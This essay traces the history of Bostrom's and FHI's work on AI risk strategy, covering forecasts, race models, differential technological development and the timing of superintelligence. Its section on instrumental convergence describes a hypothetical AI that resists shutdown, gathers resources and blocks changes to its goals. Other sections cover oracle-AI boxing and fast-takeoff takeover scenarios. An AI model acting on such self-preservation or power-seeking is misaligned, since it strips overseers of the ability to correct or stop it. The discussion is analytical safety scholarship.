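The most recent expert forecasts give dates no earlier than those in FHI's surveys. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It set a demanding standard, requiring a system to outperform even very good professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such agreement an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100, and that the median date, if it did happen, was 2050.

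AI had nearly reached one of the panel's shorter-range forecasts before the survey closed. The panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

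Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had again expected too little. "Superforecasters", who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had done worse. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

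The dates forecast in FHI's surveys have held up better than the sampling would suggest. The 10 per cent date, 2022, passed without a machine that could do most human jobs, as one would usually expect at that probability. The 50 per cent date, 2040, looked early compared with the 2016 survey's 2061, but by late 2026 it looks, if anything, late. The surveys' most useful result, which did not depend on a particular year, was that many technical researchers, including some of the most cited, saw a real chance of both human-level AI and a bad outcome within the lifetimes of people already born.

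### Why intelligence might not help

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom addressed why a highly intelligent machine would do harm, which a survey of specialists cannot explain. The first of the paper's two claims, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A machine could be very good at all of these even if its only final goal were to calculate more digits of pi.

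His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The pi machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not calculate pi while off. It would also have reasons to acquire more computers, improve its own abilities and stop anyone from changing its goal, so it could be dangerous without any hostility towards people.

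Bostrom argued that an agent could be extremely good at reaching its goals without being moved by morality at all. This was his answer to the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee moral behavior, but it cannot establish that a disaster is probable, because it is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones developers are likely to build.

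In "Thinking Inside the Box", also from 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined one possible safeguard, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. Its makers could isolate it physically, restrict what they asked it and try to shape its motives. But people would act on its answers, so an oracle with bad goals could still do harm through the people it advised. The three researchers thought an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous.

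### A model of the race

All these precautions take time and effort, and a developer with competitors may skip some of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk. It began as an eight-page FHI report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Bostrom also drew on it in his book.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

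A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point rarely makes up for a lack of ability, but if µ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a much more capable one that takes full precautions.

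Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. Now one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team swaps a rival's success for its own. The gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ.
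- It also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of races that it would have won anyway. This costs it ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

s × e/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e) = 1/2

Both teams take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Larger changes also lower a team's expected payoff. A team that stays at 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0.25, since it wins half the time and half of its wins succeed. If it drops to 0.4, it wins 59.5 per cent of races, but its payoff falls to 0.238. If it rises to 0.6, it wins only 40.5 per cent, and its payoff falls to 0.243.

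Yet both teams would be better off if both took full precautions, because each would then expect a payoff of 0.5, twice as much. This arrangement would not last without enforcement. A team that quietly lowered its precautions to 0.9 would raise its own expected payoff to about 0.54, and its rival would then have a reason to do the same.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The least expected result concerns information. With two teams and an enmity of 1, but with µ raised to 2, the same calculation gives a safety level of 1 and no risk of disaster if neither team knows anything about capabilities.

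If each team instead knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best safety level is half its capability. A strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, while a weak one takes more risk because it would otherwise probably lose. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.2. That gives the rival a nearly 20 per cent chance of success, which is better than losing, because losing is worth nothing to a team with an enmity of 1. The leader must therefore lower its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could at best draw level by abandoning every precaution. The leader can be completely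 safe only in the quarter of races where its lead is at least 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
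| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing teams' capabilities is never safer than knowing nothing about them. But when each team already knows its own capabilities, also knowing its rivals' can reduce the risk. In the fourth row, where enmity is lower and skill counts for little, making all capabilities public reduces the risk from 78 to 67 per cent.

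Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner of a crowded race is then nearly always capable enough to be careful. At µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI developers were close to the model's no-information condition. Developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was, so they could not know how near they were to building it. Public test results such as METR's now give every developer a fair idea of how its rivals are doing, which moves the real situation towards the more dangerous columns of the table.

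Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach. Their other suggestions were to merge teams, build trust between rivals and favour kinds of AI research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. An agreement on safety would need inspectors, who could hardly do their work without learning about capabilities. The equilibrium describes teams that have no such agreement, so it gives no reason to prefer secrecy to an agreement.

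### Testing the assumptions

In the model, a single winner controls the outcome. Some politicians see the real contest this way. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But if the losers can expect a share of the benefits, they have less to fear from a rival's success, which the model treats as lower enmity. In the worked example with µ = 1 and no information, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 per cent to zero. The model cannot represent a world with several advanced systems at once, where any of their makers could cause an accident after the race was over.

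The race also has only one round. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams lowering their safety little by little in response to one another, but they calculate only where this process ends. No team has a minor accident and learns from it, and none loses customers or gets caught. "To Regulate or Not" (Han and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds in which careless developers move faster but risk setbacks and punishment. It finds that when a developer can reach supremacy quickly, those who ignore safety win at society's expense and regulation helps, but that in a long race, under some conditions, society does better by encouraging some risk-taking than by enforcing safety rules.

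The model's weakest assumption is probably that precautions always slow development. In a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race*, a reader argued that developers would have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. A customer has little use for a system that ignores instructions, and developers have no incentive to skimp on safety work that makes their product better. The model still applies to precautions that delay a product without making it more attractive, such as months of extra testing for a rare but catastrophic fault.

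The same reader suggested adding a government regulator. In the two-team example with µ = 1, if a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, both teams would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. The main difficulty would be measuring safety well enough to enforce the rule. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. Real developers do not know that, and one that overestimated its precautions could cause a disaster without meaning to take any risk.

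None of this tests the model's numbers, and nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry. But people inside the industry recognise the basic incentive. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

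## Superintelligence on steering AI rather than stopping it, 2014

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, the book that grew out of Bostrom's runaway chapter, came out in 2014. Most of it explains why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous and how its makers might control it. The last two chapters turn to strategy. Bostrom expected somebody to build superintelligence sooner or later, so instead of proposing a halt to AI research, he asked how people could influence when it came, which technologies came before it and how its developers treated one another.

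### The case for danger

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people with gorillas. The gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and humanity's fate could likewise depend on a machine more intelligent than people. But people have the advantage of moving first. They will build the machine, so they can choose its goals and starting conditions.

Bostrom argues that people may get only one attempt to steer a superintelligent AI. He models the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. At first human researchers supply the effort. Once the system can do most of that research itself, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next, and its intelligence could rise very quickly unless recalcitrance rises too. The leading project might then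 get so far ahead that its machine could pursue its goals across the whole world, whatever they were.

The two claims from "The Superintelligent Will" explain why that could end badly. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Harmless-sounding instructions do not solve the problem. In Armstrong's example, a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

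Miles Brundage, a researcher at Arizona State University who had spoken at FHI's 2012 conference, reviewed the book for *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He concluded that Bostrom had refuted the case for ignoring the risk, but he also collected doubts about a sudden take-off. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, so one project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology, which weakens the link between effort and growth. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought complexity might limit machine intelligence, as it may have limited brains, since whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

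These doubts make a take-off less certain but not impossible. Brundage thought the possibility was worth studying even if superintelligence was decades away, because keeping such systems safe looked hard enough to need an early start. The arguments in the strategy chapters depend only on a take-off being possible and worth studying early.

### Eventually, somebody builds it

Bostrom did not propose a halt because he thought that somebody would eventually learn to build superintelligence as long as research continued. Some people would probably break a ban, and they might be the least careful. He also thought that changing the order and speed in which technologies arrive was easier than preventing one forever, so people who wanted to reduce the danger should work on order and speed.

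The argument starts from an idea that Bostrom (2009) had already named the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Neglecting one line of research only changes when people obtain a capability, because scientists may reach it by another route, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

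Bostrom accepted that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with endless effort, or it might be feasible but never developed. The conjecture also concerns capabilities, not their use, so a society could learn how to do something and never do it. An online reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, gives a bolder version, in which humanity eventually obtains every capability the laws of physics allow. Bostrom's argument needs only the narrower claim that people will learn to build superintelligence.

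The best objection is that people have delayed or refrained from using technologies before. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI and law, gathered dozens of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

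Maas suspects that even a long list is an undercount, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget those that were never built. When they hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

Most of these cases are compatible with the conjecture. Weavers did get the flying shuttle, and the governments that gave up nuclear weapons did not erase the knowledge of how to make them. But the cases also show that the conjecture gives little indication of when a technology will arrive. A technology that is bound to arrive may still be 250 years away, so someone who wanted that long to prepare could accept Bostrom's conjecture and still campaign for delay.

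### The trouble with relinquishment

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up the development of a technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed it in a famous 2000 essay, which called limits on the most dangerous technologies "the only realistic alternative". Bostrom thanked Joy in *Existential Risks* (2002) but thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent governments and limited surveillance, and developers can easily hide work that needs no rare materials or large factories. A ban that is occasionally broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but even one violation would be too many if it produced a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere.

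Bostrom was willing to support regulation and even force. In the same paper he imagined that a laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology, and that weapons based on it would be much easier to build than defences. He thought governments should then restrict the technology's use until the defences were ready, monitor one another closely and, as a last resort, attack a country that refused to join. He meant these measures to buy time, but he doubted that a permanent ban could hold.

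The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he points out that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power never stopped it altogether, but they plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. A technology's commercial potential depends partly on what the public will tolerate.

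Nielsen's other example is ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. The most capable AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips, so in this respect AI is easier to restrict than the hidden nanotechnology that worried Bostrom in 2002.

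The advantage may not last. Nielsen notes that small teams with limited resources can often outdo a leading AI system a few years after its release. Maas adds that abandoned technologies tended to have a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. AI has many developers and earns them money at every stage. A permanent worldwide ban therefore looks as difficult as Bostrom thought, but the same objection does not apply to a delay of some years, because a ban can slow development even if developers eventually evade it.

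Bostrom gave a more political reason for not opposing a technology in July 2014, at an Oxford conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing most good. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, took the question of whether to fund nanotechnology and showed how each new argument could reverse the answer:

- Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
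- Don't fund it, because it could lead to new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway and responsible people should get there first.
- Don't add funding, because responsible people are already ahead and more money would only shorten the time to prepare.
- Fund it at once, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project starts, and a project that starts early will take longer.
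- Oppose extra funding, because superintelligence should come first and could remove the danger from nanotechnology.
- Don't oppose it, because a small group can hardly change national funding and would lose the goodwill of scientists it needs to work with.

His final recommendation was to befriend the scientists in the hope of persuading them to add safeguards. He also said that the same pattern could apply to other technologies and that there was no clear reason to think the reversals stopped there.

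The final step depends on the group being small. A movement with wide public support, or with a government on its side, might change far more than a few safeguards, which could justify losing some goodwill. Eight years later, as proposals to pause AI were returning, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that trying not to build such dangerous machines was a basic idea that deserved at least some consideration.

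### Choosing the order

Bostrom proposed differential technological development instead of relinquishment. The principle in *Superintelligence* is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. The wording is almost the same as in *Existential Risks*, where he wanted researchers to promote, for example, vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

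The order in which technologies arrive matters most when one can protect people from another. Suppose that creating superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and creating advanced nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk, and that a safe superintelligence could make nanotechnology safe too. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both dangers separately, and its chance falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. Under the completion conjecture neither technology can be avoided for ever, so Bostrom preferred to face superintelligence first.

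Bostrom's view of when superintelligence should arrive changed. In 2002 he listed it among the technologies "especially worth promoting" and wanted it early, because it could help with so many other risks. In the July 2014 talk he wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would. In both years he preferred that superintelligence come before nanotechnology, which is compatible with wanting both to come later. But following his principle of differential technological development would have meant trying to hasten AI in 2002 and to slow it in 2014.

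Nielsen finds the 2002 passage remarkable for this reason and doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into dangerous and protective ones. A defensive missile shield may make a country more willing to attack first because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom counted surveillance as protective in 2002, but many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen still thinks the category works for simple cases such as fire-resistant building materials. For new technologies with distant effects, he suggests that independent evaluators from different backgrounds keep revising their judgements.

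Brundage had made a similar complaint in 2015. He found the principle hard to disagree with but learned little from the book about which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. He added that researchers on "responsible innovation", who study how societies can guide new technology, had already found this kind of intervention complicated.

The July 2014 talk is a partial answer to the first half of that complaint. Bostrom went through a list of developments and said which he favored. He wanted faster progress on the control problem and on the biological enhancement of human thinking, more international cooperation, and slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth was good or bad. He deliberately left aside how much anyone could influence these developments, so Brundage's question of how to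 intervene remained open.

### State risks and step risks

The case for slowing AI depends on what else could go wrong during the wait. Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from staying in a dangerous condition, so it builds up with time. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons brings another chance of war. A step risk comes from going through a particular transition and ends when the transition is over.

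*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates the difference with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient faces a small risk of death every day, and those risks add up. Surgery would concentrate a large risk into a few hours but could then give the patient many healthy years. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is likely to arrive soon enough.

Creating superintelligence is a step risk. Delaying it reduces that risk only if people use the time to learn how to make the transition more safely. During the delay, the state risks continue, including some that a safe superintelligence could have removed.

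The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year. Building superintelligence now would carry a 20 per cent risk, but doing fifty years of safety work first would cut this to 10 per cent. If the transition goes well, superintelligence ends the other dangers.

- If developers build it now, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − 0.20 = 80 per cent.
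- If they wait fifty years, humanity must first survive the wait, with a chance of 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1 per cent, and then the safer transition. Its overall chance is 0.951 × 0.90, or about 85.6 per cent.

The delay therefore adds 5.6 percentage points. The result changes with the size of the other dangers:

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Survival if developers build now | Survival after a 50-year delay |
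|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 80% | 87.8% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 85.6% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 81.4% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 70.0% |

To find the point at which the delay stops paying, call the yearly risk h and set the two chances equal:

(1 − h)⁵⁰ × 0.90 = 0.80, so h ≈ 0.24 per cent

The fifty-year delay improves humanity's chances if the risk from other dangers is below 0.24 per cent a year, or about 21 per cent over a century. The safety work also has to reduce the risk from AI enough to justify the wait. With other dangers at 0.1 per cent a year, the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk from AI below about 16 per cent.

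In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites in his 2026 paper, it is best to stop waiting when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful transition by the same proportion as a year of other dangers would lower it. If the risk from AI in the illustration kept halving every fifty years, the best wait would be about 79 years rather than fifty, with an 86.2 per cent chance of survival.

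The book's framework therefore allows slowing AI, and with figures like these it supports a long delay. Bostrom knew this, having shown in 2003 that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile in theory if they reduce existential risk. His argument against relinquishment addresses whether people can stop a technology permanently and leaves open how long they should try to delay it.

### How dangerous is waiting?

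Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and Bostrom's preference for a slower pace assumes that it is low compared with the risk from AI. Kenzi Amodei questioned this assumption in an exchange that Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), part of a weekly online reading group on the book. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading through space. Something must prevent nearly every star from producing one, and this obstacle is called the Great Filter.

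If the Great Filter lies in humanity's future, it is more likely to be a danger that strikes before AI arrives than a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom feared, since a machine that took over the galaxy would be as visible as any other coloniser. In that case, waiting would be much riskier than Bostrom supposed.

The filter may instead lie in the past, perhaps in the origin of life. Members of the reading group also suggested that an AI might destroy its makers and never leave their planet, in which case the empty sky is no evidence against such an AI. One member thought that the known dangers, even added together, were nowhere near deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes a filter in the past more likely. The argument is a reason to take unknown dangers more seriously, but it can't produce a figure for the table.

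The yearly risk may also change as societies grow richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity could be passing through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the risk for a while but improve the long-run odds by shortening the dangerous period. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use this approach to question the common belief that concern for the long term favours slower technological development. This is a serious argument against slowing everything, but Bostrom's proposal was more selective, and a society could delay AI while other research and growth continued.

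### Hardware and brain emulation

Bostrom applied the framework to computer hardware. He thought faster chips would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they were making. If a lot of computing power was already available when somebody found the right software, the machine's intelligence could also rise faster, leaving people less time to respond. Cheap computing would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected them to be less careful about safety.

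On the other hand, a very fast rise would make a "singleton" more likely, meaning a world with a single decision-making authority. He thought this might be better than several powers in conflict. On balance he still wanted slower hardware progress, though he said in his talk that the argument for this was by no means a knockdown one.

Hardware had also made the internet possible, and through it the community of people who worried about AI. Bostrom thought existing computers were already good enough for that kind of communication. The exchange in *Superintelligence 27* includes the reply that people in the nineteenth century could have said they had enough machines, and they would have been wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could tell in advance which further progress society can do without.

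The reasoning also applies, uncomfortably, to minor actions. Bostrom asked his Oxford audience to imagine a secretary in the university's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The main effect might be slightly faster progress in AI, which might make the world worse on balance. He meant the example to show how hard it is to judge even ordinary actions by their effect on the distant future. It could equally be a reason to distrust such long chains of reasoning.

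Whole brain emulation was a more awkward case, because FHI had published a roadmap for it in 2008. An emulation might inherit human values, and researchers would have some idea of how it would behave, since they know how people behave. But people are often unkind, and nobody knows how a modified emulation would act. Research on emulation might also produce "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods that its makers don't fully understand. Even if emulation succeeded, a second transition, to artificial superintelligence, might follow with its own risks. In 2014 Bostrom tentatively guessed that emulation should not get more funding, and he said his colleagues at FHI held many different views.

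### The stake of people now alive

The survival figures so far are based on the view that a happy future is equally good whoever lives in it, which Bostrom calls an impersonal perspective. He acknowledges that a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, favours faster progress toward superintelligence. Most of these people will otherwise die within the century, and superintelligence might find a way to save them.

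The 2026 paper puts figures on this. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 more years to live on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it now raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

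When Bostrom accounts for safety work done during a delay, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it.

If people now alive die at a constant rate that gives them 40 more years on average, only about 29 per cent of them would live through the illustration's fifty-year delay. The delay would raise humanity's chance of survival, but each of these people's chance of seeing a successful superintelligence would fall from 80 to about 26 per cent.

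However, average life expectancy is a poor guide here. Few people would accept killing 97 per cent of humanity at once so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, but the same arithmetic would favour it, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Grace argued in the reading group that once other technologies offer a reasonable hope of very long lives, people now alive have far more to lose from a catastrophe and should be more careful about trading safety for speed.

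Bostrom limited the 2026 paper to the interests of existing people and left the impersonal analysis for later work, so the paper is not a retraction of the case for a slower pace. But it shows how much that case depends on giving weight to people not yet born.

### Collaboration for the common good

In the book, Bostrom also uses the race model to explain why rival developers might neglect safety, and then sets out what they could gain by working together. Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 28* (2015) lists these gains as more safety, more sharing of ideas about safety, less damage from conflict, a fairer distribution of the benefits, and slower progress in AI, which would give people more time to think.

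Bostrom wanted international collaboration to start early, while nobody yet knew who would win and everyone had a reason to agree on fair terms. But few governments would join a large project before they saw its importance. He proposed that in the meantime people adopt a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. An eventual international project might need extraordinary security, including almost complete isolation from the outside world.

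One member of the reading group, a software developer, thought a huge international project would produce late and faulty software, and suggested that a small team write the system while outside teams studied it for flaws. Another expected everyone to support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage, and then to forget it. Bostrom's preference for an early start partly answers this, but a principle agreed in advance would still need some means of enforcement.

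Brundage, in comments that Grace published with her summary, pointed out that a secret international project makes sense only if AI turns out to be easy to improve. If progress is slow and gradual, the project would have to keep its secrets for decades. Like other critics of the race model, he doubted that safety always reduces performance, and he added that many AI researchers care about safety. Another reader answered that strategy should concentrate on cases where incentives are bad, because no help is needed where they are good. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but Brundage's point still affects how large the problem is.

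In his review, Brundage asked for practical detail. Companies might have less reason to race if they owned shares in one another, but the book does not explain how to bring this about in a competitive market. He thought the common good principle was worthy but hardly new, since people had long called for technology to serve shared values. He added that AI already affected billions of lives, so governing it more democratically might be important even if superintelligence never came.

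### Advice for an uncertain time

In the final chapter, "Crunch time", Bostrom explains how to choose what to work on when it is uncertain even whether a project will help or harm (pp. 255–258). Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015) summarises his criteria. The work should be urgent, so that an answer now is worth much more than the same answer later. It should be robustly good, meaning it helps in many possible futures and according to many moral views. And it should respond well to effort, so that a little more work achieves a lot.

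Focusing on urgent problems excludes much of the work scholars admire, because many questions in mathematics and philosophy can wait, and later generations or machines will probably answer them more easily. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't.

Bostrom thought two kinds of work met all the criteria. One was strategic analysis, above all the search for crucial considerations, which are ideas that, if true, would sharply change or reverse which actions look best. In his July 2014 talk, he compared finding one to carefully working out a hiking route and then discovering that the compass needle has come loose. Crucial considerations caused the repeated reversals in the nanotechnology example. Bostrom saw these reversals as a reason for caution, because a person who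 acts on the latest argument may soon discover another that supports the opposite action.

The other was building capacity, so that people would be ready to act when they knew more. This included a capable "support base" of people who took the future seriously, especially a network of informed and discerning donors. He wanted the new field to develop good habits early, such as changing course when somebody found a new crucial consideration. He also mentioned technical safety research and promoting good practice among AI developers. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) wanted to recruit talented mathematicians, computer scientists and perhaps philosophers to the control problem immediately, so that they would be in place when the challenge became clearer.

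A member of the reading group objected to the preference for robustly good work, arguing that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should choose the project with the best expected result, even if it would do harm in some futures. The member allowed that the preference could make sense if people tend to overrate their own projects, but said that Bostrom had not made that case. Bostrom came close to making it in his talk. Because new crucial considerations keep appearing, he advised people to assume that any one argument changes the value of an action by less than it seems to.

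Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, did not think the problem was urgent. He compared work on preventing AI from turning evil to work on overpopulation on Mars, and thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away. *Superintelligence 29* includes a reader's good reply that overpopulation on Mars would give clear warning, whereas the moment when safety research becomes possible might pass unnoticed or come too late. Ng's timescale also looks far too long compared with the expert forecasts of 2026.

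### Did the advice call for a university?

Much of this programme suited FHI. Its philosophers were good at strategic analysis, and conferences and fellowships were an obvious way to recruit people. Bostrom was also recommending the kind of work he already did, which is a reason to examine his argument closely.

His criteria don't require a university to do the work. Outside universities, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was studying the control problem and AI Impacts was studying the future of AI. A donor network is not an academic body, and developers can improve their safety practices without publishing a paper. In one respect, the advice went against academia, which rewards answers to timeless questions.

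The criteria do not exclude a policy push either. A campaign for particular laws would have had difficulty meeting them in 2014, because Bostrom was unsure whether several of the most obvious targets, including brain emulation and economic growth, needed more support or less. A campaign is also harder to reverse than a research project if a new consideration shows it was a mistake. But these judgements depend on what people knew at the time. If the danger became clearer and more people were ready to act on it, a law to slow AI or enforce safety could become urgent, robustly good and responsive to effort. The support base Bostrom wanted could then help pass it.

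Brundage found the strategy chapters lucid but mainly criticized them for being "fairly abstract" and offering little that anyone could act on. FHI began to respond in 2016 with the first version of a paper on government policy. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) identifies what would be distinctive about a world on the way to superintelligence and derives considerations that long-term AI policy should give extra weight. The paper brought the argument closer to government, though it offered standards for judging policies rather than a draft law.

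## New money and the Strategic AI Research Centre, 2014–2016

*Superintelligence* sold well, and its readers included some very rich people. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August 2014, and Bill Gates and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it the following year. FHI's existing funding was due to run out in 2016, but by the end of 2015 it had a share in three large new grants. One paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), a joint project with Cambridge that Bostrom led.

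### From Puerto Rico to the grant round

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity less than a year old, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. FHI already knew the organisers. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005, and Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, had also helped found CSER in Cambridge.

Bostrom's slides for the conference, *The Road Ahead*, listed what he thought had to happen next: theoretical progress on the control problem and more trust between AI developers and safety researchers. He also wanted to "create hirable safety experts", make serious AI projects worried enough to hire them, and keep the field orderly enough for people to recognise good work. This was more or less a plan for a new profession. He included policy in a "strategy track" that would run alongside the technical work, but his list of things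 to do contained no law or regulation.

He also listed the places that could do the work over the next two years: FHI, MIRI, CSER, FLI, and companies such as DeepMind. He included Berkeley and "MIT/Harvard" with question marks.

In the same month FLI published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind. Musk then committed $10 million. He had recommended the book five months earlier, but the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him giving the researchers' support as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." FHI had some part in building that support, having invited AI researchers to Oxford to discuss safety since 2011.

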